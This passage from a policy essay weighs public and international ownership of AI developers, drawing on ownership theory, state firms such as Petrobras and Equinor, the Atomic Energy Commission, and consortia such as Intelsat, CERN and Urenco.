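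A less drastic proposal is for the government to build AI alongside private companies. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) because they fear that agencies will otherwise depend on a few contractors. The difficulty is cost, since the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or some $30 billion in today's money, while the Congressional Research Service puts AI investment in the United States at close to $600 billion for 2026 alone. A public laboratory could be useful without matching that investment, especially for testing other developers' models, but it would probably not be at the frontier.

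A president could not seize the companies without authority from Congress. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed that authority. But a government can get some of what it wants through pressure. The Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* argues that the administration appears to have coerced some companies into giving it shares, or at least made permits and subsidies conditional on their doing so. A developer waiting for permission to release a model has good reason to agree to such terms.

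### When public ownership protects quality

The best-known economic argument for public ownership concerns quality that a contract cannot fully describe. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set it out in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A government can hire a company to run a prison and specify the number of beds and meals, but specifying how guards should treat inmates in every situation is much harder. Whoever owns the prison decides whatever the contract leaves open.

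In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but does harm *b(e)* to quality, while effort on quality produces an improvement worth *β(i)*. Society is best off if the manager stops cutting costs when the last dollar of effort saves only a dollar more than the harm it does, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A private owner keeps all the savings and ignores the harm, so they cut costs until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far. They also invest too little in quality, because they must negotiate a higher price with the government to profit from an improvement, and they get only half the gain.

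A public manager needs the government's approval for any change, so the government can refuse a cut that does more harm than good. But the government could also replace the manager and keep most of the value of a good idea. The manager can therefore bargain only over the fraction λ of that value that would be lost without them, and gets half of that fraction.

Suppose skipping some safety checks would take a developer $2 million of effort, save $10 million and do $30 million of harm to the public. A private owner would skip them and gain $8 million, while a government that owned the developer would refuse. Now suppose a new safety technique would take $4 million of effort to develop and be worth $10 million. In the model, a private owner would get $5 million for the technique and would develop it. If λ were one half, a public manager would get $2.5 million and would not develop it.

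Hart, Shleifer and Vishny favour public ownership when cutting costs can do serious harm that contracts can't prevent, and when innovation matters little. They think the police and the armed forces should be public, but that private ownership suits rubbish collection and weapons production. They find the case for public prisons reasonably strong, although private prisons were about 10 percent cheaper.

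Some parts of AI safety are easy to specify in law, such as a particular test or a report within fifteen days. But a law could hardly have specified how suspicious OpenAI's staff should be of the strange activity they saw before the Hugging Face attack. The model fits that kind of judgement well, along with the temptation to spend less on it. In one respect the case against private owners is even stronger than in the model. The government pays for prisons and could pay extra for better ones, whereas the people an AI system might harm are mostly not its customers, so perhaps nobody will offer the developer even half the value of a safety improvement.

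But innovation matters a great deal in AI, including in safety research, and the model predicts that public managers would do less of it. The model also assumes that the government wants the quality in question. In his ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth demanded fewer restrictions, and a government racing against China might skip the same checks a private owner would. A state could instead leave developers in private hands and take only the power to halt a release. In the model, ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, but a regulator can have the final say on safety without owning anything.

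### How state-owned companies have performed

William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the evidence on privatisation in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Three of the studies they covered followed a total of 211 companies in many countries before and after governments sold shares in them. On average, profits rose from about 8.5 percent of sales to about 12.5 percent, and roughly two-thirds of the companies became more profitable. Governments may have sold their most promising companies first, which would exaggerate the effect. Higher profits can also come from higher prices or, as Hart and colleagues feared, from lower quality.

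Evidence about harm to the public is more relevant to safety, and it does not favour state ownership either. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how well public and private operators complied with two American environmental laws, using data on more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act, and 20 percent more likely to commit a serious violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more violations of health standards than private ones.

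Regulators were also more lenient with public power plants and hospitals, which were 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined when they broke the law. Konisky and Teodoro explain that a fine on a public utility falls on taxpayers or customers, and that the utility's managers can appeal to politicians for help. Public operators may also differ from private ones in ways the data did not capture. Still, the result weakens the case that a state-owned developer would be safer because it does not need a profit. Managers who must keep prices down and cannot easily raise money also have reasons to neglect safety.

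Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company in which the government holds most of the votes, shows how badly a state owner can fail. From 2014, investigators found that building contractors had formed a cartel, overcharged Petrobras and passed part of the money to its executives and to politicians, including some in the governing coalition. The company wrote off 6.2 billion reais (about $2 billion) for the overpayments. The government had also made Petrobras sell fuel below cost to hold down inflation, which was legal and probably cost the company more than the overpayments did.

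Brazil's auditors reported suspicious costs at several Petrobras projects years before prosecutors acted. Congress blocked the money in the 2010 budget, but President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed the block. Prosecutors and courts later sent powerful people to prison, but the Supreme Court annulled many of the convictions, including Lula's, and found that the judge in his case had been biased. Investors who had bought Petrobras shares in New York sued there and got $2.95 billion in a 2018 settlement. Brazil's citizens, who were the company's largest owner through the state, got no such compensation and in effect paid part of the settlement.

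Norway handled its oil company, now called Equinor, much better. In 1972, parliament created both the company and a separate agency to oversee the oil fields, while a ministry made policy. In the 1980s, politicians worried that the company was getting too rich and powerful, so they moved much of its share of the oil fields into a separate state account. When a refinery at Mongstad went about 6 billion kroner over budget, the board and the chief executive lost their jobs. The state still owns 67 percent, and private shareholders have held the rest since the company was listed in 2001.

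Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil, so its success may owe more to its institutions than to any particular structure. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the company, the regulator and the ministry worked best where the state had capable officials and real political competition. Countries without these sometimes did better by leaving most of the work to one competent body. On this evidence, Norway would be a safer owner of an AI developer than a state where one party or family chooses the company's managers, the regulators and the judges.

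### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

The United States once kept nuclear technology, which was new and dangerous, almost entirely under public ownership. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear materials and ran its bomb programme. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe.

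The commission did not always tell the public what it knew. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in 1965 raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, but the commission published it only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. It also assured people living downwind of its bomb tests in Nevada that they were in no danger. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1990, after many of them had died.

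Congress had set up a powerful joint committee to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission, but most of the committee's leading members strongly favoured nuclear power and often pressed the commission to move faster. A court checked the commission more effectively in 1971, when the D.C. Circuit ruled for opponents of a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. It held that the commission's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act", and it required the commission to consider environmental harm seriously before licensing a plant.

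The Commerce Department already combines some similar roles in AI. It holds the shares in Intel, promotes American AI exports, decides which chips companies may sell abroad, and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. If the department also held 5 percent of OpenAI, or if a president had promised voters a yearly payment from AI shares, an official who found a dangerous flaw in a model would face pressures much like those on the commission's engineers. Putting the shares and the testing in separate agencies would help, particularly if the testers answered to Congress and could publish their findings without permission.

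Congress made that kind of separation for nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the commission and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Many of the old commission's staff moved to the new one. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the new regulator still had some of the old commission's habit of promoting the industry.

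## International consortia: proposals for AI and the record of CERN, Intelsat and Urenco

A government that owns a developer can use it for its own ends, and people in other countries have no say. One possible remedy is an international consortium, a body that several states own, fund and govern together under a treaty or other agreement. No consortium builds frontier AI today, but states have jointly run a physics laboratory (CERN), a satellite network (Intelsat) and a uranium enrichment company (Urenco) for decades, and several writers have proposed AI projects modelled on them.

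### Four designs for a shared AI project

The most ambitious proposal would allow only one developer of advanced AI in the world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a single, highly secure facility and a global ban on anyone else training a model with more than a set amount of computing. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, took about six times as many to train, so the ban would have covered far more than frontier models.

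Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Private developers say they cannot do this alone because rivals would overtake them, but MAGIC would have no legal rivals. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries. Only a small, vetted group would work on the most advanced systems.

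Hausenloy and colleagues give no rule for voting and no formula for contributions, and they set aside the question of whether states would ever agree. *Taking control* (2023), a later paper on the same idea, says MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, and innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. But many world leaders did not win a free election, and without a voting rule nobody can say whether the United States, China or the facility's own director would have the last word. This omission is serious because MAGIC would be a monopoly, so anyone who captured it would have no competitor.

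Forethought, a research organisation, has published much more specific proposals. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends learning from Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network. MacAskill then drafted a treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warned that the specifics were almost certainly wrong. Under the draft, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would hold 15 percent between them. The project would give 10 percent to countries that kept to its rules and sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes.

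Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut them all down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

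European proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the physics laboratory near Geneva. *CERN for AI*, a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would put researchers in one place and computers in up to five others. It would admit like-minded countries from outside the European Union, and the participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* describes the aim as "building AI systems people can trust".

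Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, argued in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 for a network of nonprofit laboratories with public funding and multilateral oversight. They would study how to keep powerful AI safe and how to defend people against systems that escaped control. With several laboratories, one captured or mistaken director could not ruin the whole effort. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a similar variant of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, but warn that it would be harder to secure.

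| | Owners | Votes | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | States that sign the treaty | No rule given | Member states, with no formula given | Vetted researchers; members share the benefits |
| Intelsat for AGI | US 52%, other founders 15%, others up to 33% | By shareholding, for states only | Shareholders, mostly in proportion to their stakes | Members can buy advanced chips; other countries that follow the rules get limited use of the models |
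| CERN for AI | European governments, perhaps with partners | One per state, if it copied CERN | Governments and businesses | Participating governments and businesses |
| Bengio's network | Nonprofit laboratories | Independent boards under multilateral oversight | Governments | The laboratories, which would keep dangerous results secret |

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission has used CERN's name for its AI plans more than it has copied CERN's structure. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €50 billion investment plan, which Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025) described as fulfilling the Commission's promise of a CERN for AI. The schemes that followed included large computing centres in several countries and research grants. Science|Business' *The European Commission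 is playing with words* argues that these fall far short of what Europe needs. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single pan-European centre with CERN's independence.

The Commission has also supported the development of a specific model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition with one winner, and EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5 percent of its computing capacity for a year. The Commission chose a group led by Domyn, an Italian company. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the group will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters for all 24 official EU languages. The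 Commission's support for the project does not make European states joint owners of a developer.

France, Germany and the Commission came closer with the Frontier AI Initiative, a nonprofit they planned to launch in early 2026. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected it to be the best-funded nonprofit AI project in the world, but thought its success would depend on choices its founders still had to make about security, leadership and sharing resources. Bengio had meanwhile started his own laboratory, LawZero, in June 2025. It was a nonprofit of the kind he had proposed, but without the governments, and had about $30 million from donors.

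Governments outside Europe have shown less interest in building AI together. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, mainly to coordinate rules and share technology. That September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Any project that included the leading developers would need American consent, so its designers have to explain what the United States would gain.

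### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international ownership. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, designed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules.

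Under Baruch's timetable, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the new system of control was working. The Soviets would therefore have had to admit inspectors and end their own bomb programme while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union wanted to start by banning and destroying the bombs, which would have meant the Americans disarming without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building one.

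The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviets, who tested their first bomb in August 1949. Better timing might not have saved it. The Soviet programme was already under way and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, so perhaps neither government wanted a deal enough to take the risk.

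MAGIC would have the same timing problem. If American companies stopped first, the United States would lose its lead before it could be sure that China had stopped too. If China accepted limits on its chips first, it would be relying on an American promise to hand over the most advanced work later. Hausenloy and colleagues would have member states check one another's compliance. These checks are essential, but states would have to trust them before giving up anything important.

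They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as evidence that states can cooperate against a shared danger. The precedent is encouraging, but cooperation was easier in that case because manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals. A government that expects AI to decide the outcome of the next war has no substitute for having the best AI.

### Intelsat and votes based on use

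Intelsat let the United States keep control at first, so the leading country did not have to give up its lead. In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. According to Forethought, the United States chose to work with partners because it wanted to win friends in developing countries during the Cold War and feared that AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

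The 1964 Intelsat treaty gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Later members could take no more than 17 percent in total, so their joining could not reduce the American quota below about 50.6 percent.

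The United States could therefore block anything, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 votes in addition to its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 additional votes. Those three countries could then supply the votes even if all of Europe objected.

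A company, Comsat, cast the American votes and managed the network. Telephone companies and other communications carriers owned half of Comsat, the general public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. This arrangement helped Intelsat move quickly. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and could reach every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But the other members relied on a manager that belonged to the dominant member and had its own commercial interests.

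They accepted this partly because the arrangement was temporary. The treaty committed everyone to negotiate a permanent one, and European countries expected to have better technology and more bargaining power by then. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in 1973. Votes on the board still depended on how much each member used the system, but no member could cast more than 40 percent. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the board members, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could therefore no longer block anything without allies. Each state also had one vote in a separate assembly, which could mostly only make recommendations on policy.

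The American share fell as other countries used the network more, but at 19 percent in 1996 it was still the largest, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By then the United States had been encouraging private competitors for about a decade. These competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) adds that Intelsat's managers had also come to think that decisions among so many governments took too long. Intelsat had 148 member countries when it transferred its satellites to a private company in July 2001. In 2004 the company's board agreed to sell it to four private investors.

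Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will share a valuable technology if it can keep control during the early years. But those years could matter much more in AI. The United States could lose influence over satellites in the 1970s because the early choices had not given it permanent power over the other members. MacAskill's draft treaty would postpone permanent arrangements until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. By then, if AGI had given one country a decisive military advantage, its partners might have little left to bargain with.

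Tying votes to use also leaves out people who are affected by a technology without using it. This mattered little for satellites, since a village without a telephone lost nothing when other people made calls. But AI could put people out of work in a country that hardly uses it, and Intelsat's rules would give that country very few votes.

### A vote in an imagined AI consortium

Suppose eight countries own an AI consortium, and each country's share of the votes is based on how much it uses the consortium's computers. The countries are deciding whether to release a new model, and the safety staff want three more months of testing.

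| Member | Share of use, and votes under the 1964 rules | Votes under the 1973 rules (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 40 |
| Britain | 9 | 11.9 |
| France | 7 | 9.9 |
| Germany | 7 | 9.9 |
| Japan | 6 | 8.9 |
| Canada | 5 | 7.9 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5.9 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 5.9 |

The United States, Japan and Canada, which have 71 votes together, want to release the model at once. If the consortium treated releases as Intelsat treated launches, the three countries would need 72.5 votes (the American 60 plus 12.5), so their proposal would fail. After 60 days the requirement would drop to 68.5, and they could release the model a month before the safety staff were ready. The other five members could delay the release, which might be useful, but could not insist on the full tests.

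The 1973 rules would make release harder. They cap the American vote at 40 and divide the remaining 20 votes equally among the other seven members. The three supporters would have about 57 votes and need 66.7, so they would also have to persuade Britain. Waiting 60 days would not help them.

Suppose that the consortium's managers may continue training a model unless the members vote to stop them. The United States wants to continue, but all seven partners want to stop. Under the 1964 rules, the partners have only 40 votes and lose. The partners therefore have real influence only over actions that need approval. A rule that required a vote only before release would not have covered the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

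MacAskill's plan has a similar weakness. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders hold 67 percent of the shares, so together they could just reach that level. But if companies bought all the shares on sale, and neither their shares nor the free ones counted as votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could reach two-thirds alone. The plan's summary also requires six of the nine founders to agree, which would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty omits this requirement, presumably by mistake.

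### CERN's equal votes and unequal bills

Twelve European states founded CERN in the 1950s. Each member has one vote in the governing council (UK Treaty Series, 1960), while contributions broadly follow national income. CERN lists Germany's share for 2026 as 20.4 percent, France's as 13 percent and Estonia's as 0.17 percent. Germany therefore contributes about 120 times as much as Estonia but has the same voting power.

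CERN's large contributors have some extra protection. The *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) states that in the committee that advises CERN's council on money, a majority must also include countries that pay at least 51 percent of the contributions. The council can approve that report by a simple majority of the states voting. But governments that pay a large part of the budget have power even when they lack the votes. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states supported building the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine. Germany and Britain held out for larger contributions from France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, and the council approved the project only that December, after a compromise.

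CERN did not finish the collider until 2008. Particle physicists could wait because nobody else was about to build a better one. An AI consortium that took fourteen years to complete a project would be far behind private developers unless its members banned those developers' work, as MAGIC would. It would also need a much larger budget than CERN's. Judging by the German figure, CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year in total, roughly equal to one day of American AI investment.

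CERN's members also find it easier to trust one another because the laboratory has few secrets. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Physicists can obey the military ban by not designing weapons, but an AI laboratory would find it harder, because a model that writes good software can probably also help with cyberattacks, and publishing the model would make it available to every army. An AI consortium could still refuse military contracts, but governments would want to know how its models could help their enemies.

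### Urenco's three vetoes, and the theft by A. Q. Khan

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that could also produce material for bombs. Its founders therefore had to share a technology that they could not publish. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE own the other third.

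Urenco's managers run the business, but a committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises security, safeguards against weapons use, and transfers of its centrifuge technology to other countries. The committee decides unanimously, so Germany can veto a transfer even though its government owns no shares in Urenco. States that wanted a say over an AI developer could copy this arrangement without buying the developer or agreeing on how to run it.

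Urenco can also sell the benefits of its technology while keeping the designs secret. Before it built an enrichment plant in New Mexico, the governments made a treaty with the United States. The plant's American operators use sealed centrifuges whose design they may not examine. AI developers similarly let customers use a model over the internet without giving them a copy. A consortium could offer poorer countries the same kind of access.

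But the three governments' vetoes did not stop the best-known theft of nuclear technology since the 1940s. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he spent more than two weeks there translating secret German documents on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions and later lost his job. The Dutch authorities had Khan moved to less sensitive work but did not arrest him, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan with the designs and a list of suppliers.

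Pakistan used centrifuges based on those designs to enrich uranium for bombs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so the agency could watch him. If so, poor security at the subcontractor explains how he got the designs but not why he was able to leave with them.

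The committee could refuse an official request for centrifuges, but Khan bypassed it by taking German secrets from a Dutch subcontractor that neither Germany nor Britain supervised. Every country that joins a consortium adds staff, suppliers and security services that the others must rely on. The danger is probably greater for AI, because Khan still needed years and hundreds of parts to build centrifuges, while someone who stole a finished model could run it on whatever chips they could find.

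Keeping everything on one guarded site would help secrecy but not guarantee it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States hid the purpose of the Manhattan Project for years although some 130,000 people worked on it. The public did not know, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Forethought would limit the founders mainly to countries that already share intelligence with the United States. This makes sense for security, but Britain was such an ally, and a smaller group of governments represents fewer people.

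### What citizens could do about a consortium

Citizens of a member state could influence a consortium only through several intermediaries. They elect a parliament, which usually chooses or at least supervises the government. The government appoints a delegate, and the delegates together appoint a director. If the consortium released a dangerous model, voters in one country could punish their own government, but that government could reply that the other members had outvoted it. Members also tend to negotiate in private, so voters might never learn how their delegate had voted.

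The courts offer little help, because states usually give international bodies immunity from lawsuits. In 2008 two people sued in Hawaii to stop CERN's new collider, fearing that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction, and the European Court of Human Rights refused another group's request for an emergency order. Physicists had good evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, but neither court examined that evidence before the machine started. People with similar fears about an AI consortium might have a much stronger case and still find no court that would hear it.

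Citizens could more easily challenge a project run by the European Union. They elect the European Parliament, which helps decide the budget, and an auditor and an ombudsman can investigate EU bodies. Individuals can also ask the EU's courts to annul some decisions that directly affect them. CERN is outside this system, so a "CERN for AI" that copied its legal form would lose one of the main advantages a European project could have.

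Any of the projects that seem politically possible would leave out most of the world. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but under MacAskill's plan it would get only about 0.9 percent of the shares free. Those shares would entitle it to some of the profits but not to a seat on the board, which requires more than 1 percent of the investment. India could buy more shares, though poorer countries might not be able to afford them. MacAskill concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.
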